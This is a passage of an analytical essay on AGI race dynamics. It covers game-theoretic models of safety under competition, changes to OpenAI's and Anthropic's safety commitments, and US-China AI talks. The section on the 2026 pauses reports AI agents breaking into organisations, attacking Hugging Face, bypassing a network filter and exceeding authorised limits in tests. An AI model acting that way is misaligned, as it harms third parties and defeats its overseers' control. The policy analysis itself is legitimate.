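When control is certain, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better for us whatever the rival does. When control can fail and the rival holds back, we score 70 by holding back too and 60 by racing. With these scores, holding back is the better reply to a rival who holds back whenever a country racing alone has less than a 70 per cent chance of keeping control.

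Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, by 24 to 12. That would change only if the extra hurry cut the chance of keeping control to below 20 per cent. So the danger of losing control is a much better argument against starting a race than against joining one that will go on regardless. *Against racing to AGI* argues that no real rival is certain to race, so it takes no position on how to respond to one that is.

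Game theorists call the new situation a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Both sides do best if both hold back, but each needs enough confidence that the other will. With the numbers after the arrows, we should hold back if we think the rival is more than about 55 per cent likely to do the same. More generally, Katzke and Futerman point out that the confidence required is always less than certainty and falls as the advantage of mutual restraint grows.

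### A smaller risk, or a smaller prize

Defenders of racing can object to the score of 20 for a rival's victory. A government that thinks foreign domination is as bad as losing control of AI would set that score at 0. Any chance of keeping control would then make racing the best reply to a rival who races.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with its own survival might reason this way. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, with results it considers equally bad. So it builds, even though this risks human extinction. But the example assumes that building first removes all danger from China. If there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that China will attack or win even if the United States keeps control, and that outcome is counted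 as equally bad, the total risk of building rises above 20 per cent.

This disagreement is partly about values. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

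Defenders can also argue that a lead too small for domination could still strengthen a country's position in negotiations or improve its chances of winning a war. Amodei, for instance, hopes that the coalition of democracies he proposes could eventually make accepting its terms a better option for its adversaries than competing.

Mateusz doubts that the United States could turn such a lead into lasting influence. China is close behind, so the United States would have little time to use its lead. It also did not attack Moscow in the 1950s, when it was ahead in nuclear weapons. Hacking would not be an easy alternative to an attack, because Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, took years to prepare, and China would be a harder target.

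These objections are stronger against threats than against offers, because a country can offer to share medicines and cheap energy without being willing to attack anyone. But the rival will accept only if it expects catching up to be slow or expensive, and a few weeks' lead in models would not persuade it of that. This is why Amodei's plan relies so heavily on restricting chips.

If the first country to build AGI gains less, coming second is also less dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a winner without a decisive advantage can't dominate the other countries, at least if they act together, and that they may eventually catch up. So defenders of racing who claim only that winning brings bargaining power can't use the threat of foreign domination to justify a large risk of war or of losing control of AGI.

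## Whether a careful developer makes the race safer by joining it

The break-even condition treats each party's carefulness as fixed. But a laboratory decides how careful to be while it is competing, and a close rival may make it less careful than it intended. Game theorists have modelled this choice since 2013. Their models can now be compared with the records of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both entered the field in the name of safety.

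### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has won, the other teams' precautions don't affect that probability.

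Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to µ, so when µ is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

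In an example with e = 1 and µ = 2, Team A has a capability of 1.4, Team B has 1.0, and both know these figures. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.8, and B could beat it with any safety level below 0.2. B would do so, because even a small chance of its own success is worth more to it than A's victory. To stay ahead, A has to cut its safety level to 0.4. This raises its score to 1.0, which B could match only by dropping all precautions and making a disaster certain. A therefore wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

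More generally, suppose A leads by L and chooses safety s. If B lets A win, B can expect (1 − e)s. If B overtakes, it has to accept a safety level just below s − L. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − L is no greater than (1 − e)s, which gives the highest level of safety A can afford:

**s = L / e, up to a maximum of 1**

If enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, A could justify a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent.

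If a third team with a capability of 1.3 joins the original race, it doesn't win, but it cuts A's lead from 0.4 to 0.1. A's safety level falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 per cent. A newcomer lowers the danger only if it leads the field by more than A did, which here requires a capability above 1.8. A newcomer that refuses to cut any corners on safety needs a lead of at least e to beat a rival that is willing to take risks.

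If A left the two-team race, B would have nobody to beat and would take every precaution. This result assumes that every team fears a disaster equally and judges the risk correctly. Supporters of premise 3 think their rival would be careless even with no competitor, and the model contains no such rival. The model counts more against the idea that a careful developer will stay careful, since A starts with a clear lead and still gives up most of its precautions.

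The same two teams behave differently if each knows only its own capability. In equilibrium, each sets its safety level to its capability divided by en − e + 1, where n is the number of teams. Here that is half its capability, so A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.5. A still wins, but the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to 30 per cent because A doesn't know how close B is.

If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, each sets its safety at µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. In this example, both teams choose total safety. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 0.05, and the extra risk of disaster would cancel the gain.

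Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2:

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, more knowledge does too. Armstrong and colleagues call the danger from knowledge an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

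Both results have exceptions. When enmity and µ are low, a race can be safer if every team knows every other team's skill than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

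### What rivals know about one another

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a higher score improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. The race's "decisiveness" is how much a higher score improves those odds. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improves the odds more.

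Whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on how much luck affects who wins. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, the degree to which a lead determines the winner, is above 6. At that level, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Someone who believes that a small lead in AGI decides the outcome should therefore worry more about published capabilities than someone who expects several winners, and should also expect the race itself to be more dangerous.

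Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical cases. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was closer than Americans had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race with its neighbours. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they can't be used to test it.

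A larger lead isn't always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies. In the model, a trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A careful country that pulls far ahead of a bitter enemy could therefore make that enemy more reckless.

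None of these models allow rivals to watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing (holding back so that safety research can keep up) is not. When it is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, and in between the firms could settle on either.

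Pacing firms in this model behave much as premise 5 requires. To protect its own profits, a leader goes a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. But pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because one of them can build a larger lead before the other responds. Secrecy therefore makes the race more dangerous here, the opposite of the 2013 result. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that faster detection can also backfire, because firms that only partly trust each other may each wait for proof that the other has stopped rather than stop at once.

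These models also differ on whether greater danger slows a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting. So a developer can't assume its rivals will slow down once the danger becomes obvious.

### Whether rivals follow a careful competitor

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for careful entry. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a disaster becomes more likely. With enough firms in the market, every firm races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno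 de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In the same model, a careful party can help in two ways. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A government project designed to put safety before speed could also lead private firms to be more cautious. Both work only if rivals believe the careful party will stay cautious even when it falls behind.

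Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about setting an example. In his model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one laboratory cuts its capability research from 50 per cent of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same low level would lower it to 6 per cent, so the careful laboratory achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would. After a small cut by one laboratory, its rivals slow down if the prize for commercial leadership is large compared with what every surviving firm keeps, and speed up if it is small.

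Gan's model also suggests how much the risk might fall if a careful developer's safety methods spread. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive for everyone, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if laboratories kept developing at the same speed. But in the model they respond by racing faster, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

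Competition doesn't reduce safety in every model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a study of profits along the AI supply chain, concludes that competition among downstream firms, which build on a provider's language model, generally increases investment in safety. This could apply to a race for AGI only if customers could recognise the relevant dangers and take their business elsewhere. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, but may also hold back so that rivals do the risky experimenting. Another entrant could be useful in the second case.

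*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such races. It analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player advanced 1 step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development, which paid more immediately but raised the risk of a personal setback at the end. The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions, that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that a person's general appetite for risk would matter.

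When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often, and players who were ahead chose it less often. This effect of position was barely statistically significant in the fullest analysis, and not significant in a similar one that left out each player's opening choice. The stakes were small and the risks fell only on the player who took them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a company would act when facing a shared catastrophe. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a careful developer would stay careful after falling behind.

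### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they argued that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. It limited this ambition by promising to step aside for a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI.

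Such a promise could matter in a race because it would remove a competitor just when the leader was under the most pressure to cut corners. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside body to decide whether a rival was careful enough. It has never publicly said that another project met the conditions.

Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. In a post on his personal blog that month, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that drives people to do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so widely that nobody held the ring. This reverses part of the earlier reasoning, because the Charter would have concentrated effort in one careful project at the end. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had stopped repeating its promise to step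 aside without formally withdrawing it.

The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes that OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. The filing for 2022 described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", without needing to make a financial return. The filing for 2024 described it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is weak evidence of a change in conduct, since the newer wording closely follows the mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 Charter.

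The change that dealt most directly with competitors came in April 2025, when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on safeguards for its most dangerous models. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

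There is a sensible argument for such a clause when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by refusing. The argument is much weaker when the danger is loss of control, because a second uncontrollable system adds danger whatever the first company has done. The clause also weakens premise 3 by letting a careful developer lower its standards in response to a careless one.

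Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and to report regularly on risk.

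Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if the others carried on. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is premise 4 applied to a company already in the race. If this reasoning is right, the 2023 pledge would have done harm in the situation it was written for.

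The new policy fits premise 5, since only a company with a lead can use one up. But a different company typically took the top place on Epoch AI's index after about seven weeks, so a company would rarely have a significant lead, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant. The 2023 pledge had the further advantage that rivals could have taken it as the kind of binding commitment that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. By withdrawing it under competitive pressure, Anthropic gave rivals a reason to doubt its later commitments.

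### Safety methods that rivals took up

Defenders of careful entry can point to safety ideas that spread among developers. Within eight months of Anthropic's 2023 policy tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to do the same. Anthropic can take some credit, but the British government had already asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023, and outside researchers were promoting the same idea.

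Technical research spread too. In October 2023 Anthropic published a method for breaking down a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. By the following summer OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released work using the same kind of tool. Independent researchers had published a similar method a few weeks before Anthropic, so the basic idea would have appeared without the company, though a company with large models could test it at a scale the independent researchers could not.

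A method developed for safety can also speed up the race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements of which behaviour was better, which they saw partly as a way to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used a descendant of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which made the model both easier to direct and commercially successful. Any assessment of premise 4 has to include both effects.

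The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited. It also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Published frameworks therefore show that rivals copied the form of each other's policies. The record of actual delays is the evidence needed to tell whether developers follow those policies when doing so becomes expensive.

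### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's decision not to release its first Claude in 2022 was an early delay of this kind. It gave the world a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In 2026 both companies stopped some of their work after their own systems had caused harm or escaped restrictions:

- **Anthropic, July and August.** On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.
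- **OpenAI, July and August.** OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the deployment of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned run of such training stayed on hold until 28 August.
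- **OpenAI, September.** On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI stopped that run and also paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.
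- **OpenAI's shelved release.** Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, passed on a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

The summer pauses did little visible harm to the developers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run, and Anthropic released a new model on 1 September. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model during the autumn pause, which was broader and had no end date. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September, so customers had evidently not left in large numbers. The loss of research time is harder to judge from outside.

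Most of these pauses were responses to incidents. A company whose agents have attacked another firm has strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and find out why, whether or not it is ahead. Using a lead for safety, as premise 5 describes, would mean slowing down to do safety work before anything had gone wrong. The GPT-6.1 Astra case comes closest, since OpenAI found the problem in internal tests and gave up a planned release while competitors kept launching products. But OpenAI was already under pressure from the earlier incidents, and it isn't clear that it had a lead.

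The pauses are still evidence against the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped valuable work without waiting for an agreement, and neither lost its place among the leading developers as a result. But the pauses lasted weeks, and people who want to use a lead to work on alignment usually have months or years in mind.

The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September does not require such pauses. Gan notes in his November paper that it covers internal controls and audits, sets no penalties and lets each company choose its speed. In his model, devoting 25 per cent of computing power to safety instead of 5 would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the laboratories would also put more into capability research. So audits could help without slowing anyone down, if they actually increased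 safety work.

### How much one entrant speeds up the field

Premise 4 also depends on how much a new developer speeds up the others. Nobody has measured this, and it is hard to measure because each laboratory entered only once. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google rushed out a chatbot and merged its two main AI research groups. But Google had already built large language models, and falling costs and better chips were pushing every company in the same direction. The timing of Google's response is good evidence that ChatGPT led to earlier product releases, but weaker evidence about how much earlier AGI will arrive.

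A new developer may also draw staff and money away from its competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so at first their company moved expertise between laboratories as well as adding to the field. Later it raised money and bought computing power, some of which might otherwise have gone to its competitors. An estimate of Anthropic's effect on the race therefore needs to subtract the research that these people and resources would have produced elsewhere, and to include how rivals responded to the company.

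The models differ on exactly this point. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare industries with the same total resources, so an extra firm shifts resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each new laboratory brings its own computing power. His figures are the most explicit estimates of what an entrant does:

| Competing laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
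|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

On these numbers, the third laboratory shortens the period by almost ten months and adds 22 percentage points to the risk. A fourth shortens it by about three more months, and a fifth has no effect, because by then every laboratory is already spending the model's maximum on research. The first careful developer to join a small field would therefore do far more harm than one that joins later, when the field is crowded.

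Gan presents the figures as illustrations. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that three competing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. He chose how strongly the market rewards an early finish, which nobody has measured, so that the model would produce that result. Halving that reward lengthens the three-laboratory race from 18 to 29.4 months, slightly more than removing a laboratory does.

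## Whether agreement is possible, and whether talk of a race prevents it

In Gan's model, a rule that bound every laboratory did far more good than restraint by any one of them. Premise 6 of the build-first argument is that no such agreement can come in time, so a careful party has to race. People who accept this often picture the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement is much easier to keep in a stag hunt, where both sides do best by holding back if they trust each other. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

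### The two games in numbers

*Against racing to AGI* starts from payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma and then lowers two of them. Katzke and Futerman give payoffs for a stag hunt. The table shows one side's payoff in each situation. The numbers are illustrative, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | The same game with two payoffs lowered | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
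| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| We race alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| We hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but under their numbers a government still has little reason to hold back. Racing alone has the same payoff as mutual restraint, and racing has a higher payoff than restraint if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

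The situation is a stag hunt only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. The danger of losing control could make this true, especially if human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this difference between extinction and domination but leave it out of their numbers.

In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on how likely we think the rival is to hold back, a probability we can call p. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

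| Chance that the rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | Prisoner's dilemma: race | Stag hunt: hold back | Stag hunt: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 2.10 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 3.80 | 9.00 | 1.90 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, but in the stag hunt, two governments with identical interests can end up either racing or holding back, depending only on what each expects the other to do.

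Katzke and Futerman infer that even verification that is far from perfect could make cooperation possible. But the 11 per cent threshold depends on scoring holding back alone only one point below mutual racing. If holding back alone scores −20 instead of 0, a government needs to be more than 72 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. A government that expects the loser to be dominated would choose a number like that, and such a government is also the most likely to find the build-first argument convincing. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is nearly as bad as domination for everyone in it, since it could end in war or in an AI that nobody controls. People who agree that the game is a stag hunt can therefore still disagree about how much trust an agreement needs.

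### How a claim about a race can make itself true

If the game is a stag hunt, anything that lowers trust can start a race that neither side wanted. One way this happens is the security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make the other side less safe and prompt it to respond. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article, cited by Katzke and Futerman, that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, because the same chips and models can find weaknesses in a country's own networks or in someone else's.

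A race narrative can set off the security dilemma in four steps:

1. Officials in one country say that it must build AGI first, or its rival will dominate it.
2. The rival's leaders hear this as a plan to dominate them.
3. They respond by spending more and sharing less.
4. The first country takes the response as proof that the rival was racing all along.

Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies shows how the second step could happen. He hopes that military superiority will lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Amodei offers this as a way to protect democracy, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it gives the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to fear for their security. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a rival may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is no longer feasible.

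The fourth step is a mistake in reasoning, and it can be a large one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose American analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that China is sprinting towards AGI, and then learn that it is spending heavily on its own chip factories. That spending would be 95 per cent likely if China were sprinting, but might still be 80 per cent likely if it weren't sprinting and couldn't buy the best American chips. The news should then raise the analysts' estimate only to 34 per cent. But if they forget about their own government's chip controls, they may think the spending would be only 20 per cent likely if China weren't sprinting, and their estimate then jumps to 67 per cent.

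### How China has reacted so far

*Against racing to AGI* argues that talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy but doesn't test the claim. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment reacted to their opponent's actions, not to talk of a race. A more direct test would show people in both countries the same news about AI, with and without race language, then ask whether they supported safety rules or a treaty.

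China's reactions to American export controls are easier to observe. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

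Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, called this a "spiral of additional export controls" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. She thought Xi Jinping, China's leader, should negotiate "night and day" to stop it and avoid cutting off rare earths. Two days after the new rules, Xi embraced President Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. So American restrictions have sometimes led China to retaliate and sometimes made its government more eager to talk.

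Neither response is a rush to build AGI. Beijing has been trying to build a domestic chip industry since well before the 2022 controls, so even that effort is only partly a response to them. Fear of losing a race was probably not the only reason for the November rules, since The Straits Times links them to divisions within the Trump administration and they followed a scandal over possible chip smuggling.

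American talk of a race did not stop China from proposing cooperation. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. He was speaking at an annual conference in Shanghai, so the timing may have had little to do with the American plan. The proposal was also an easy way to make China look cooperative. But China would have had less reason to make it if it had taken the plan as a signal to race.

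### The calls to slow down in 2026

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole field. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model.

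If Altman and Musk meant what they said, the race between their companies looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. But such statements are easy to make, and someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also want competitors to believe them. Katzke and Futerman describe a public promise as a relatively weak way to bind oneself, because breaking it damages only one's credibility. A stronger form is a conditional commitment, in which one party credibly promises to hold back if the other does. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators has this form, but none of these three men promised to slow down if the others did.

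Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later, he and six companies signed a voluntary accord, but it doesn't provide the industry coordination that Amodei had asked for, let alone an agreement with China.

### What the United States and China agreed

Trump was negotiating with China about AI while rejecting limits at home, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in Fortune in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The two governments had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Those talks did not cover chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global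 Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade negotiations.

When Xi visited Washington later that week, the governments agreed to keep discussing the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next round of talks would take place in November, according to China's foreign ministry, cited in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* lists possible topics that Bessent named, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

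The results of the November round are only partly clear. Before flying to Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the dialogue's aims included sharing good ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. English-language reports of the trip mention no formal session of the dialogue, although officials may have held one without publicity. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

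The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his remarks. But this pledge is weak in several ways:

- **It is not in writing.** No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
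- **The Chinese account is vaguer.** Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.
- **Nobody has defined it.** The Czech report asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.
- **Nobody has explained how to check it.** TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had said how it would monitor compliance.

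Xi and President Biden had already agreed on part of this idea in November 2024, when they said that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Race talk didn't prevent these agreements. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026), describes Trump announcing "joint guardrails" with China at a press conference where he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". SI is short for super intelligence, his administration's name for AI. Bessent treated the race and the military pledge as very different matters. He said American laboratories had to stay ahead because they were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

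Both governments can want to avoid an accidental war or a runaway AI agent while each still wants to build AGI first, just as the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Agreements on shared risks show that the two governments can cooperate on AI, but premise 6 is about an agreement that would make racing unnecessary. Nothing signed or announced in 2026 limits how fast either country develops AI.

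Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any deal harder. But he thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. In terms of the two games, talks could lower what each government expects to gain from racing alone, and so turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

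### How good verification has to be

Verification can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries with the payoffs in the first column have agreed to hold back, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. A country gets 3 if it keeps the agreement, 4 if it cheats and nobody notices in time, and 2 if it cheats but the other side catches it early and both race. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating yields 4 − 2q on average, which is less than 3 when q is above one half.

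Inspections have to be more reliable when the prize for winning alone is bigger. If that prize is worth 20 instead of 4, cheating is worth 20 − 18q, where q is the chance of being caught, and q has to be above 94 per cent to deter it. So if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, people who believe that a secret lead would bring world domination are right to demand very good verification. In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, a country that cheats gets at most 2 when it could have had 10, so if it trusted its rival it would have no reason to cheat, even without inspections. They think inspections may be useful mainly for creating the first trust, which would then grow as each side saw the other keep its word.

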